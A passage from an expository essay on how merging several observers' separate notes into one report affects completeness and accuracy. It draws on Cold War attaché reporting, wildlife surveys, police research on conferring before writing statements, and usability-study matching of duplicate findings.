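# Merging Several Observers' Reports into One: Gains and Losses in Intelligence and Evaluation Work

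## What a pooled report is and what it is meant to achieve

A pooled report is one document that a group makes by merging the notes of several observers and reviewing the result. Intelligence officers work this way when several of them can watch the same event, and so do people who inspect software for defects, count wildlife from aircraft or test AI models for failures. In Moscow during the Cold War, for example, Western military attachés (officers posted to an embassy to follow the host country's armed forces) regularly photographed Soviet parades and compared the results.

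David (2018), in *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target*, explains why the parades were worth observing. For most of the year, Soviet missiles sat in buildings, silos and submarine tubes, where neither spy planes nor satellites could photograph them. Overhead pictures also did not show an aircraft's underside or engine inlets. At a parade, someone with a handheld camera could photograph much of what was otherwise hidden.

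In April 1965 the US Army's intelligence staff, under the Assistant Chief of Staff for Intelligence (ACSI), considered a proposal for two attachés to fly home straight after the May Day parade with undeveloped film, which an Air Force division in Ohio would process and analyse. ACSI rejected this change in its *Memorandum of Non-Concurrence* (1965), for reasons that amount to a short description of pooled work. The American attachés had a "successful joint effort" with the British, the Canadians and often the French, and usually developed the allies' film. The foreign photographs had often been better than the American ones. The allied attachés also took part in the first technical analysis, on the spot, which gave the Army's technical work "a much broader base". ACSI added that a courier, however well qualified, could not replace the person who had taken the picture.

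ACSI was defending its own people's place in the work, and it did not count the weapons that American film alone would have missed. The memorandum is good evidence that experienced officers valued the allied notes and pictures, but it does not show how much they gained from them.

### Observers, items, completeness and independence

An observer here is anyone who watches the event or examines the system firsthand and takes notes. An item is one distinct thing that an observer says happened or exists, such as a new missile on a truck, a count of tanks, or a defect in a program. An item can therefore be false. Completeness is the share of all real items that the report contains.

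The same notes can be more or less complete depending on the unit counted. In *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* (Schlossberg, Chase and Griffin, 2016), observers counted elephants from a plane over the Okavango Delta in Botswana. On average, an observer detected 76 per cent of the herds but 87 per cent of the individual elephants, because the herds that people missed were mostly small.

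Observers are independent when one observer's chance of missing or misreporting an item does not depend on what the others report. On the elephant flights, two observers sat one behind the other and watched the same strip of ground. To keep them independent, Schlossberg and colleagues hung an opaque cloth between them and set up the intercoms so that neither could hear the other call out a sighting.

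Intelligence officers have a grading rule for the same concern. ETURWG, a working group on the representation of uncertainty, has circulated a credibility scale in which a report gets the top grade, "confirmed by other sources", only if it certainly comes from a different source than the information already on file. If nobody can guarantee that, the report gets at most the next grade, "probably true", even when earlier reports make it look well established. The caution is reasonable, since two people can agree because they share an error.

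### What was seen and what is believed

Merging observations differs from averaging forecasts or opinions, although people describe both as pooling. For example, in 1965 Moscow replaced the May Day parade with one on 9 May, for the twentieth anniversary of the Nazi surrender, and three new missiles appeared in it. According to David, American analysts first took the truck-mounted one for a new version of the SCUD, a missile they already knew. They later concluded that it was a completely new intermediate-range missile. Their observation of a new missile on a truck still held after they changed their judgment about what kind it was.

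In the mid-1950s, up to ten of the new Soviet BISON heavy bombers flew together in rehearsals for a May Day parade. The US Air Force combined this sighting with estimates of Soviet factory capacity and sharply raised its forecast, from 50 of the bombers in service by mid-1957 to 247 built by the end of that year. Flights by the U-2 spy plane eventually showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range bombers. More observers at the rehearsal, with better notes, could have settled whether nine or ten aircraft flew, but they could not have corrected the forecast, because it depended on an inference about factories.

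ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

The distinction also affects how reports are combined. When five forecasters estimate next year's bomber production, they all answer the same question, and some of their errors cancel in the average. Omissions in observers' notes are harder to interpret. An attaché who did not write down a missile may have missed it while changing his film, so his omission does not mean he saw that there was no missile. If only one of three observers recorded a missile, the merged report should not average their counts. Merging therefore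 mostly means adding together what each observer recorded, then deciding which entries to believe.

Counts lie in between. In the elephant surveys, when both observers had seen a herd but neither had a photograph, Schlossberg and colleagues took the mean of the two counts. When both had photographs, they tried to identify the individual animals and counted every one that appeared in either picture. Suppose one observer counts 12 elephants and the other 14. The mean is 13, but merging the pictures could give 15, which is more than any average of the two counts, because each picture can show animals that a bush hides in the other.

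### Three aims, and how they conflict

People pool reports in order to miss less, to remove individual mistakes, and to give the reader one usable account.

In 1965, the Army wanted the allied film so that it would miss less. The reason to compare the notes as well as collect them is to remove mistakes. If one observer misreads the number of wheels on a launcher, a second photograph can correct the error.

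The wish for one usable account comes from the reader, and President Truman expressed it forcefully. The CIA's *A Look Back ... The President's First Daily Brief* quotes his recollection that each department's information service had been "walled off from every other service". Reports reached him from everywhere, and nobody outside the White House weighed them together. The State Department's history of the period describes him as wanting all the relevant information in "a single package". From 15 February 1946 he received a Daily Summary, which a small central staff compiled from the departments' cables. After a dispute over who should advise the President, it was to contain only "factual statements".

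Embassy staff have produced the same kind of document from their own observations. Scott (1966), in *The Face of Moscow in the Missile Crisis*, describes the US attachés in October 1962, when the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba had brought the two countries close to war. They drove, walked and rode the subway around Moscow looking for signs of preparation. They checked whether officials were evacuating government offices, whether there were more or fewer trucks on the streets than usual, and how long the food queues were. The Army, Navy and Air Force attachés sent Washington one joint report a day. If they had reported separately, a reader in Washington would have had to reconcile three accounts of the same queues without having seen the queues himself.

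These aims conflict. A single account is short, so it leaves things out. The first Daily Summary had six items on two pages, and for some months its editors had no access to intercepted signals, so the President's single package lacked a whole class of source. The aims of missing less and removing mistakes conflict more directly. An entry that only one observer made may be a real item the others missed or that observer's error, and the two look alike on paper, so a stricter editor removes more mistakes but also loses more real items. Discussing the entries is the obvious remedy, but discussion can also lose items that someone had correctly noted.

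### How much several observers find together

How much pooling can add to completeness is a matter of simple probability, at least in the ideal case. Suppose each observer notices any given real item with probability $p$. One observer then misses it with probability $1-p$. If $n$ observers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance that at least one of them notes it is

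$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 3$, the probability that all three observers miss an item is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they should note 93.6 per cent of the real items. One observer notes 60 per cent and two note 84, so the third adds less than ten percentage points and a fourth would add less than four. The finished report can be no more complete than this, because these figures count everything the observers wrote down before anyone strikes an entry out.

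Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to eleven studies of software interfaces. In some studies experimenters watched users at work, and in others evaluators checked the interface against a list of design principles. The curve fitted most of the datasets closely, but the fitted value of $p$ averaged only 0.31, which means that three people would find about two thirds of the problems. The value also depended heavily on the evaluators' expertise. For one telephone banking system, $p$ was 0.21 among evaluators with no usability training, 0.38 among usability specialists, and 0.58 among people who knew both usability and that kind of interface. By the formula, three evaluators from the first group would find about half of the problems, and three from the last group would find about 93 per cent.

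The formula requires the observers' findings to be independent. If the second and third observers copy the first, the team stays at 60 per cent. Independence is plausible when observers work separately, and Nielsen and Landauer thought it nearly obvious for evaluators who inspect an interface alone. But they found that single evaluators did slightly better than the fitted curve implied, which a small positive correlation between different people's findings would explain.

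The formula also assumes that all items are about equally easy to notice, and usually they are not. Schlossberg and colleagues put the chance of detecting a lone elephant at 65 per cent and that of detecting a herd of more than 25 at nearly 100. If half the items at some event are easy, with $p = 0.9$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.3$, the average is still 0.6. But three observers now find 99.9 per cent of the easy items and 65.7 per cent of the hard ones. That is 82.8 per cent overall, well short of the 93.6 per cent the formula gives for $p = 0.6$, because the extra observers mostly see the easy items again. It therefore seems safest to treat the formula's result for an average $p$ as an optimistic estimate.

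### The running example

The rest of the comparison uses one invented case. Three observers, A, B and C, watch the same event, which has 50 real items to note. They work independently and differ in skill. A notes 30 of the real items, B notes 25 and C notes 20. Each also notes three false items that the others do not, and all three note the same fourth false item.

| Who noted the item | Real items | False items | Notes |
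|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | 1 | 21 |
| A and B only | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| A and C only | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B and C only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A alone | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| B alone | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C alone | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Nobody | 6 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **10** | **87** |

The observers hand in 87 notes, which describe 54 distinct items, 44 of them real and 10 false. Their notes on the real items overlap exactly as expected if each observer misses items independently. The chance that all three miss an item is then the product of their individual chances of missing it, which vary with skill, or 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. Together they miss six of the 50 real items, so the pooled report is 88 per cent complete before any editing.

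The person merging the notes doesn't see the table's "real" and "false" headings or its row for items that nobody noted. Of the 28 entries with a single witness, 19 are real and 9 are false, but the notes don't show which.

The size of the missing row can be estimated, within limits. Nielsen and Landauer estimate it from the rate at which second observers add new items. If one observer finds $F_1$ items on average and a pair finds $F_2$ between them, then $p = 2 - F_2/F_1$, and the total number of items is $F_1/p$. Here, counting real items only, $F_1$ is 25 and $F_2$ is about 37.7, which gives a total of about 51, very near the true number. Estimates in practice are rougher. With four evaluators, Nielsen and Landauer's estimates had a standard deviation of 21 per cent of the observed total. The result also depends on the statistical model. For the elephant flights, on which observers recorded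 308 herds, one model gave an estimate of about 22 herds missed by both observers, and another gave 9.

False items distort the estimate further, because the person merging the notes cannot exclude them until someone identifies them. With all 87 notes included, $F_1$ is 29, $F_2$ is about 44.7, and the estimated total is 63. The list has 54 items, so by this estimate nine are still to be found, when the actual number is six.

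## Taking each observer's account before they talk

In the running example, A, B and C wrote their notes without talking to each other. Observers seldom do that unless somebody tells them to. People who have just watched something unusual together compare impressions on the way back to the car, so each has heard the others' versions before starting to write. The person in charge therefore has to decide early whether the observers will write separate accounts first or a joint account from the start.

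Joint accounts are fairly common. The American attachés in Moscow sent one a day during the missile crisis. *Writing Alone or Together* (Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen, 2018) reports that Dutch police officers regularly submit a single report signed by two or more of them, although experts from a dozen other countries said that the law in their countries requires individual reports. Talking first also has an advantage. The barristers Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover have criticised British police officers for conferring, or discussing an incident before writing it up, but they consider it very obvious that a witness may remember a completely forgotten detail as soon as someone else mentions it.

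### What talk does to memory

Collaborative inhibition is the finding that people who recall something together produce less than the same number of people working alone, when a researcher combines the solo workers' results and removes duplicates. Researchers call the people who work alone a nominal team, because they are a team in name only. People who produce their result by discussion are an interacting team.

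Members of an interacting team can easily overlook the loss. Hope and Gabbert point out in *Memory at the Sharp End*, a review of research on witnesses who talk to each other, that such a team usually remembers more than its best member. Everyone can therefore come away thinking the discussion worked. The loss shows only when the team's account is compared with what the members would have written separately.

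According to Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, the most widely cited explanation is that people search their memories in different orders. One observer goes through a parade minute by minute, another by type of vehicle, and each interruption makes the other lose their place. The review tests this explanation's predictions against the published experiments. Lack of effort does not seem to be the cause, as Vredeveldt and colleagues note, so urging people to concentrate will probably not help.

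Marion and Thorley also examined what people remember on their own after a joint session. Their analysis of 27 effect sizes, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Group Work Can Harm Memory*, found that joint recall generally improved later individual recall, and part of the gain may come from seeing or hearing the material again. This is useful for someone learning a list of words, but the gain is harder to interpret in a witness, because a detail reported after a colleague has mentioned it may come from the witness's own memory or from the colleague.

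This kind of borrowing is called memory conformity. After witnesses discuss an event, their individual reports become more alike because each takes over details from the others. Hope and Gabbert describe an early experiment, from 2003, in which witnesses watched one of two films of the same simulated crime, shot from different angles so that each contained details the other lacked. Of the witnesses who discussed the film with a partner, 71 per cent later reported at least one of two details that they had learned from the partner and could not have seen. A borrowed detail may be true, since the partner did see it, but in a merged report it looks as if two witnesses saw it when only one did.

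People borrow details from each other for several reasons. Some want to avoid an awkward disagreement, and some sincerely think the other person remembers better. Others forget where they got the detail. When researchers later asked witnesses where each borrowed detail came from, the witnesses wrongly attributed about half of them to the event itself. Asking "did you see that yourself?" after a discussion is therefore a weak check. Confidence matters too. In one experiment, people led to believe that their memory was better than their partner's tended to bring up the critical details first, and whoever brought up a detail first was more likely to influence the other.

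The investigation of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing shows how witnesses' accounts can change after they talk to each other. Three employees of a vehicle hire company had met the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, when he collected his truck. At first only one described an accomplice. After the three had talked, the other two also claimed to remember a second man, and investigators put a great deal of effort into looking for him but didn't find him.

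Discussion can also improve a report, because partners correct each other's mistakes. Researchers call this error pruning and measure it as the reduction in errors compared with a nominal team. Hope and Gabbert cite a 2016 experiment with pairs of witnesses who had known each other for 31 years on average. Interviewers questioned them individually, then together. In the joint interviews, the pairs made fewer errors than nominal pairs and did not report less.

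Vredeveldt and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between findings of conformity and findings of pruning mostly to method. Researchers who study conformity usually plant a particular error and follow it from one witness to the next, without counting how much the witnesses get right or wrong overall, while those who study joint recall count the errors that arise naturally. Both effects can occur in the same conversation. A group might correct five of its six mistakes but pass the sixth on to every member. Its report would then contain fewer errors, but the remaining one would be much harder to find.

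### Police officers who wrote together

Many experiments on joint recall use simple written material. Police studies are closer to real observation work, but most of them compared a group with a single officer, and the group nearly always does better. Vredeveldt and colleagues instead compared two officers writing together with two officers writing apart.

In the study, 86 Dutch police officers took part in pairs in a live training exercise. A dispatcher sent each pair to a man who had been sitting in a parked car for hours, and later radioed that there was a warrant for his arrest. The researchers had put a carving knife in the car door. In 23 pairs, the officers wrote separate reports first and a joint one afterwards. The other 20 pairs began with the joint report. The researchers filmed every exercise, and two coders checked each detail in the reports against the recordings without knowing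 how each report had been produced.

| What each pair wrote | Distinct details | Share of details that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate reports, added together | 127 | 6.1% |
| A joint report from the start | 91 | 7.1% |
| A joint report after separate ones | 87 | 3.9% |

Pairs who wrote jointly from the start recorded 28 per cent fewer details. The gap was clearest in details of what the officers and others had done. Joint reports mentioned the knife, the detail most likely to matter in court, at least as often (13 of the 20 joint reports, against 13 of the 23 pairs of separate reports). Writing jointly from the start did not clearly reduce errors, since the difference between 6.1 and 7.1 per cent could easily be chance. Vredeveldt and colleagues suspect that police culture is responsible, because officers learn to present a united front and not to contradict each other.

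Officers who had written separately beforehand made fewer errors in the joint report, 3.9 per cent compared with 7.1 per cent among those who had not, probably because writing commits a person to a version. An officer who has not thought about the colour of a jacket may accept a colleague's "red", but one who has already written "black" will notice the difference and may feel bound to raise it.

The joint reports that followed separate ones also show how much pruning removes besides errors. These officers had their own reports in front of them and were told to use them to check that they had forgotten nothing, yet the joint report contained about 40 fewer details than the separate reports did together. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight wrong details per pair in the separate reports and three in the later joint one. So the pairs dropped four or five errors along with some 35 details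 that were not wrong, or about eight for every error. This calculation is rough, and some of the lost details were probably trivial. Officers who were describing the same eight minutes for the second time may also have been less thorough. An editor who keeps the separate reports still has the details missing from the joint one.

Stephenson, Clark and Kniveton (1989), in *Collaborative Testimony by Police Officers*, had reached a similar conclusion from experiments with officers and students. Joint testimony left out potentially useful information, which they attributed to the group deciding what is relevant and omitting the rest. They also found a danger in letting one member speak for the group, because that person uses the written report as a substitute for memory instead of an aid to it. They accepted collaboration but recommended that individuals remain responsible for their own testimony,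 since two people testifying separately can reveal more than their joint statement contains.

### Police officers who talked and then wrote alone

Observers can also talk first and then write separate statements, as British officers used to do. *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers* (Hope, Gabbert and Fraser, 2013) tested this with 300 armed officers who took part in an interactive staged crime. Some conferred while writing their statements, some did not confer, and others wrote an independent statement before conferring and could then revise it.

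Conferring made no overall difference to the accuracy or content of the final statements, but it did spread errors. Vredeveldt and colleagues report that the officers talked in groups of four to six, and that almost half of the errors one officer mentioned in the discussion turned up in at least one teammate's statement. No errors spread this way among the officers who had written their statements first, although 59 per cent of those officers changed their statements after talking. Officers who had conferred were also more confident in their accounts than officers who had not, but no more accurate.

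The strongest evidence in favour of conferring comes from the Force Science Research Center, an American group that studies how officers behave under stress. In Police1's *Stress & memory*, the group describes an experiment with 46 armed London officers. In teams of two or three, they walked into a mock hospital lobby, where a man with a hostage and a shotgun burst through a door and fired. Afterwards, some officers wrote reports and others gave interviews. Some in each group first conferred with their teammates for up to 20 minutes.

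The 14 officers who conferred before writing recorded 314 correct details about the things they had been focusing on and made only two errors. Those who wrote without conferring had an error rate more than four times as high. In the interviews, officers who had conferred made about 25 per cent fewer errors, with no clear difference in how much they reported. All but one of them said they had learned nothing new from their colleagues. Bill Lewinski, who led the research, concluded that conferring should be considered a legitimate way to get the most complete and accurate memories from officers.

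### Whether the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each group of researchers compared.

| Study | With discussion | Without discussion | Amount reported | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | Joint testimony | Individual testimony | Useful information left out | Risk of a shared bias |
| Vredeveldt and colleagues | One joint report per pair | Two separate reports, added together | 28% less | No clear difference in rate |
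| Hope and colleagues | Individual statements after talking | Individual statements | No overall difference | Same accuracy, but errors spread |
| Police1, for Force Science | Individual accounts after talking | Individual accounts | No clear difference | Fewer |

The Force Science researchers measured how well each officer did individually. That suits a court that will hear one officer, but it does not measure how much a team knows. Suppose three officers each report 20 details. If they have talked and all report the same 20, the average is still 20, but a merged report will contain only 20 details when it might have contained 40. The average error rate also hides copying. Three officers with one error each may have made three different mistakes, which comparing their notes could expose, or they may all have made the same one.

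The results do conflict on one point. Lewinski found that conferring made individual accounts more accurate, and Hope and colleagues found that it did not. Hope's result deserves more weight because it rests on 300 officers, whereas Lewinski's figure of two errors comes from 14, who can have formed at most seven teams. The written reports all had so few errors that one careless officer could have changed the ratio considerably. Lewinski himself was "still suspicious" of the most extreme comparison, between officers who conferred and wrote and officers who did neither, because one group was small. Police1 announced a follow-up with more than 300 officers under Lorraine Hope, which appears to be the 2013 study. If so, the London force and its staff association paid for both experiments, so a difference in sponsors does not explain the different results.

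In the running example, the separate notes of A, B and C contain 44 of the 50 real items. If the three had given a joint account from the start and lost 28 per cent, as the Dutch pairs did, they would have reported about 32 items, hardly more than the 30 that A noted alone. The 28 per cent figure comes from pairs and from a different kind of event, so it can only suggest the size of the loss.

If the three observers talk first and then write separately, they may lose fewer items, but the number of witnesses to each item becomes unreliable. Nine of the false items in the example have one witness each. If the observers mention all nine in conversation and almost half of them spread, as they did among the armed officers, about four gain a second witness. The person merging the notes then sees five false items reported by two or more people, instead of the one that would have appeared in independent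 notes. Copying also makes any estimate of how many items everybody missed unreliable.

The evidence that writing first prevents this is good but not entirely consistent. Both the Dutch and the British officers did better when they wrote before they talked, and several laboratory studies found the same. But Hope and Gabbert also cite a 2009 experiment in which recalling an event made witnesses more open to suggestion afterwards. Even then, separate notes are worth having because they preserve what each observer reported before the suggestion.

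### How the British rules on conferring changed

For decades British police officers wrote up their notes together and treated this as a right. They relied on *R v Bass* (1953), although Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover observe that the case concerned notes of an interview with a suspect, not of an incident that officers had watched. Other witnesses had no such freedom, since the courts have long held that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other.

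The rules began to change after May 2008, when police in London shot dead Mark Saunders, a barrister who had been firing a shotgun from the window of his flat. The officers conferred before recording their accounts, and a legal challenge followed on the ground that this made an effective investigation impossible. The court rejected the challenge, partly because a ban on conferring might have led the officers to stop cooperating. But the judge, Mr Justice Underhill, warned that an officer who has heard colleagues' accounts may in good faith include things he did not see, or suppress things that do not seem to fit. The Association of Chief Police Officers then amended its firearms manual to tell officers that they generally had no need to confer before writing, and that if they did, they must record when, where, with whom, about what and why. A representative of the Police Federation, the officers'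 staff association, called this an attack on their professionalism.

The Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), which investigated deaths after contact with the police, wanted a stricter rule. The Justice Gap reported that the IPCC's draft guidance told officers not to communicate with other witnesses about an incident before or after giving their accounts, and advised forces to keep officers apart until they had given them. The Police Federation of England and Wales objected in *IPCC guidance will do little to instil trust* that many people take separation as a sign of guilt. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, sided with the officers on separation, according to the headline of Police Professional's *Post incident procedure APP rules against officer separation*. The IPCC's successor, the IOPC, still preferred immediate separation in its 2018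 draft guidance.

The College of Policing's *Post-deployment* (2013, last updated March 2026) covers cases in which someone dies or is seriously injured after police discharge a weapon. Its current rules are a compromise in which officers should not confer before giving either their first account or a later, more detailed one, but forces do not have to separate them routinely. A commander separates them only if it is safe, necessary and practical, and separation is usually unnecessary when a supervisor is present to prevent discussion and nobody is under suspicion.

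The College sets out the accounts in stages. A brief situation report goes to the control room at once, and a manager then establishes the basic facts, if possible from someone who did not use force. Before going off duty, each officer who directly witnessed the incident writes a personal initial account, subject to legal and medical advice. The detailed account usually follows after at least 48 hours, and anything an officer remembers later goes into an additional account. Officers time-stamp each account when they finish it.

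The College also guards against officers' accounts being influenced by sources other than colleagues. Where practicable, officers should not watch the remaining ammunition being counted until they have given their initial accounts, in case it changes their memory of how many shots they fired. They write the initial account without watching camera footage. If they see footage before giving the detailed account, they must say so and, as far as possible, separate what they remember from what they saw in the footage.

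### A working procedure

Police rules serve criminal investigations, in which each witness may have to defend a statement in court. Observers preparing a pooled report need less formality, and they have more reason to talk at some point because they want a complete list. They can still work in much the same order, with each observer giving an account before they talk.

1. Each observer writes alone, from memory and from any notes made during the event. The observer adds the time and hands the account to someone who stores it where nobody can change it.
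2. The observers then discuss what they saw, with someone keeping a record of the discussion.
3. Anything that an observer adds or changes afterwards goes below the original text, with the time and the source: the observer's own later recollection, a colleague's remark, or a photograph or recording.

An addition by A might read: "15.20, after discussion. Two fuel trucks behind the launchers. B mentioned them, and I now remember one." The person merging the notes can include the trucks in the merged report and still see that only B reported them without prompting. If A had added the trucks to the first account instead, A and B would seem to have reported them independently.

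How the first account is taken also affects how much it contains and how accurate it is. The London officers who were interviewed gave two to four times as much information as those who wrote, but they averaged more than five errors each, while those who wrote averaged less than half an error. Lewinski thought that interviewers had pressed for details the officers could barely have noticed, and that the officers had guessed to fill the gaps. He added that errors tend to increase when interviewers keep interrupting. It therefore seems sensible to let observers finish their account before asking questions, and to mark which details came from their answers.

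Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover proposed a similar procedure for the police, with a sound recording of the discussion. They rejected the easier alternative of letting officers read each other's notes in silence and then write a supplement, because an officer might adopt an important detail from a colleague's note and invent a reason for remembering it. Observers at a parade have less to gain from this than witnesses in a prosecution, but those who want to appear attentive may still do it. If nobody can record the discussion, noting who first mentioned each new item still helps.

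Identical wording, or the same unusual mistake in several accounts, suggests that the accounts were not independent. Robert Dziekanski died in Vancouver in 2007 after Canadian police used a Taser on him. An inquiry criticised the officers' "surprisingly similar accounts of the incident" and traced the similarity to their discussions. Agreement on the main events is not suspicious in itself, since everyone was watching the same thing.

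Taking separate notes first adds their full writing time. The Dutch pairs needed about 38 minutes for a joint report, and those who had already written separately were no faster. If three observers each write for half an hour, the report arrives half an hour later and takes an extra hour and a half of work. A 38-minute joint session takes the three of them almost two hours of combined work. When there is time for only one of the two, separate notes are the better choice if completeness matters most, because they contain more and someone can still merge them. However, the observers then have no chance to correct one another.

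Skipping the separate notes is justified when someone has to act before the observers could write anything. The College makes this exception for operational and safety-critical information, and asks officers to document the exchange. An observer who sees a gunman run into a building should tell colleagues immediately. The exception covers that message but not agreeing on a full description.

After a man murdered the Swedish foreign minister in Stockholm in 2003, police put the witnesses in one room to wait for their interviews. One witness mentioned a camouflage-patterned military jacket. Several others then described the same jacket to the police, who searched the area for it and included it in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt. Although the police were in a hurry, each witness could have written down a description in a minute or two while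 waiting. The police would then probably have based the first alert on several different descriptions of the clothing, and they would have known that they were uncertain about it.

Observers who have already talked should still write separate accounts, after being warned that some of what they heard may be wrong. Hope and Gabbert cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which such warnings halved, on average, the misinformation that people reported. Because some misinformation remains, whoever merges the accounts should not count the observers as independent witnesses to anything they discussed.

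## Deciding when two notes describe the same thing

After A, B and C hand in their separate accounts, someone has to decide which notes describe the same item. The running example has so far skipped this step by treating the 87 notes as if they were numbered by item, which real notes are not. A might write "tanker lorry behind the last launcher" and B might write "fuel truck, rear of column". Until someone judges whether these are one vehicle or two, nobody can count the items, count the witnesses to each item or measure how far the observers agree.

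### Two opposite mistakes

The person who matches the notes can fail to merge duplicates, so that one fuel truck is listed twice. The total is then too high, and each entry shows fewer witnesses than the truck had. The person can also merge notes about different things. If there were two fuel trucks, one disappears from the report, and the other seems to have two witnesses when it had only one.

Suppose the matcher in the running example misses the duplicates for ten items that exactly two observers noted. Each of those items then appears twice, so the list grows from 54 items to 64. If the matcher instead finds every duplicate but also merges ten pairs of unrelated items that had one observer each, the list shrinks to 44.

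| | Correct matching | Ten duplicates left apart | Ten wrong merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 54 | 64 | 44 |
| Entries with one witness | 28 | 48 | 8 |
| Average agreement between two observers | 30% | about 21% | about 40% |
| Estimated number still to be found | 9 | 20 | 6 |
| Real items actually missing | 6 | 6 | up to 16 |

Agreement here means the number of items both members of a pair noted, divided by the number at least one of them noted. The estimates use Nielsen and Landauer's formula as before, with the false items included.

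The observers' notes are the same in all three columns, yet their measured agreement ranges from 21 to 40 per cent. The estimates are even more misleading. Overlooked duplicates suggest that the observers missed a great deal, so someone may send out a fourth observer for little gain. Wrong merges make the list look nearly finished when it is least complete. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out, so a plausible total is no evidence that the matching is right. A matcher who made all twenty mistakes would still arrive at 54 entries.

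### The evaluator effect

Researchers have studied this step most closely in usability testing, where evaluators watch people use a program or website and list the problems they run into. When several evaluators watch the same recordings, differences between their lists can't come from watching different events.

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together the evaluators reported 93 distinct problems, of which 20 per cent were reported by all four and 46 per cent by only one. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports more overlap for severe problems, with 41 per cent reported by all four evaluators and 22 per cent by only one.

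Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, including four that only one or two evaluators had each noticed on the tapes. A single evaluator's report could therefore easily have left out a problem that two evaluators ranked among the worst.

People who evaluate the same system by the same method report markedly different problems, a finding known as the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies, in which the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. The effect appeared among both novices and experienced evaluators, and in both simple and complex systems. Hertzum and Jacobsen partly blame vague criteria, which let evaluators accept anything as a problem. Experience doesn't seem to be enough to remove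 the effect. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen gave recorded sessions to 19 experienced professionals, who each reported on average only about a third of the problems their group found.

Every one of these figures depends on how someone matched the observers' notes, so none is a pure measure of how much people overlook. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 results and found a median agreement of 27 per cent, with a range from 4 to 75. Only one of the studies defined how its researchers decided that two statements described the same problem. Some of the spread certainly comes from real differences in method, since the median rose to 59 per cent when all evaluators had watched the same users. Readers cannot tell how much comes from stricter or looser matching without knowing the rule each team used.

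### How 119 notes became 38 problems

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues show the matching step by step in *Is What You See What You Get?* Four researchers watched 16 videos of people looking for a flight on an airline's website and wrote 119 notes. Two of the four first removed 18 notes in which a researcher had repeated one of their own points in slightly different words. Matching notes across researchers removed another 40 and left 61. The team then removed 23 suggestions and observations that did not describe a problem, leaving 38 problems, 18 of them noted by only one researcher.

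Some matches were easy, such as two evaluators' notes that the site reset the user's search filters after the first flight. Others were more doubtful. In one note, an evaluator complained that the travel insurance page was cluttered and that its yes and no options were hard to find. In another, an evaluator proposed putting the flight details where the message about trip coverage was. The team merged these notes into one entry about the clutter and lack of clarity on that screen, although a designer could act on either note and ignore the other. The article also gives the note about flight details as an example of a suggestion that the team removed from the list, so it is unclear whether the final entry is based partly on that note.

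Broad entries also raise apparent agreement, as Sauro's team points out. Almost any complaint about the insurance page would match "the insurance page is unclear", so four evaluators with four different complaints would seem to agree completely. High agreement on a vague entry is a warning sign, and the reviewer should read the notes behind it.

### Whether there is a correct matching

To test the matching itself, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) asked 50 novice evaluators to match the problems from their usability tests, individually and in teams, and ten experts to match the same problems independently. The novices preferred the teams' matchings, and agreement seemed to improve somewhat when team members had first matched alone. But the evaluator effect was about the same size whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching, with agreement at about 40 per cent. The three fundamentally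 disagreed about which problems matched. Similar agreement figures can thus come from quite different lists, just as twenty mistakes in the running example can leave the total at 54.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that researchers should not assume that a correct matching exists, and should see matching as a way of making sense of the problems. This is persuasive for usability problems, because people decide where one problem ends and the next begins. "The menu is confusing" and "users can't find the print command" may be one problem for whoever redesigns the menu and two for whoever writes the instructions. It is less persuasive for physical objects. If two notes each report a fuel truck behind the launchers, there were either one or two trucks, whatever the matcher decides, and a photograph could show which. Observers' notes usually contain both kinds of item, such as vehicles and "unusual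 activity at the ministry". The matcher should try to find out how many vehicles there were, but for the activity can only choose a level of detail and keep to it.

In a second experiment by the two researchers, reported in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), 52 novices each used one of four techniques to match the same descriptions. One technique joined problems that would have similar solutions, another matched problems while setting priorities for the application's owner, and the other two used published frameworks for analysing usability problems. The techniques produced different numbers of groups, with different problems in them, so the rule for a pooled report should suit the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know how many launchers the other side has needs one entry per launcher, while someone tracking where a unit is moving may need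 only one per column.

### Merging alone and merging in pairs

People often work together to match notes because they expect a partner to catch their mistakes. Law and Hvannberg, in *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems* (2008), compared working alone with working in pairs. Ten students read detailed reports on two people's use of an e-learning platform, then listed the problems and merged duplicates on their own. About a week later, they met in pairs to combine their lists. The ranges below cover the two tasks in the study.

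| | Merged | Discarded | Kept as separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 39–51% | 10–13% | 39–48% |
| Working in pairs | 77–81% | 10–15% | 8–9% |

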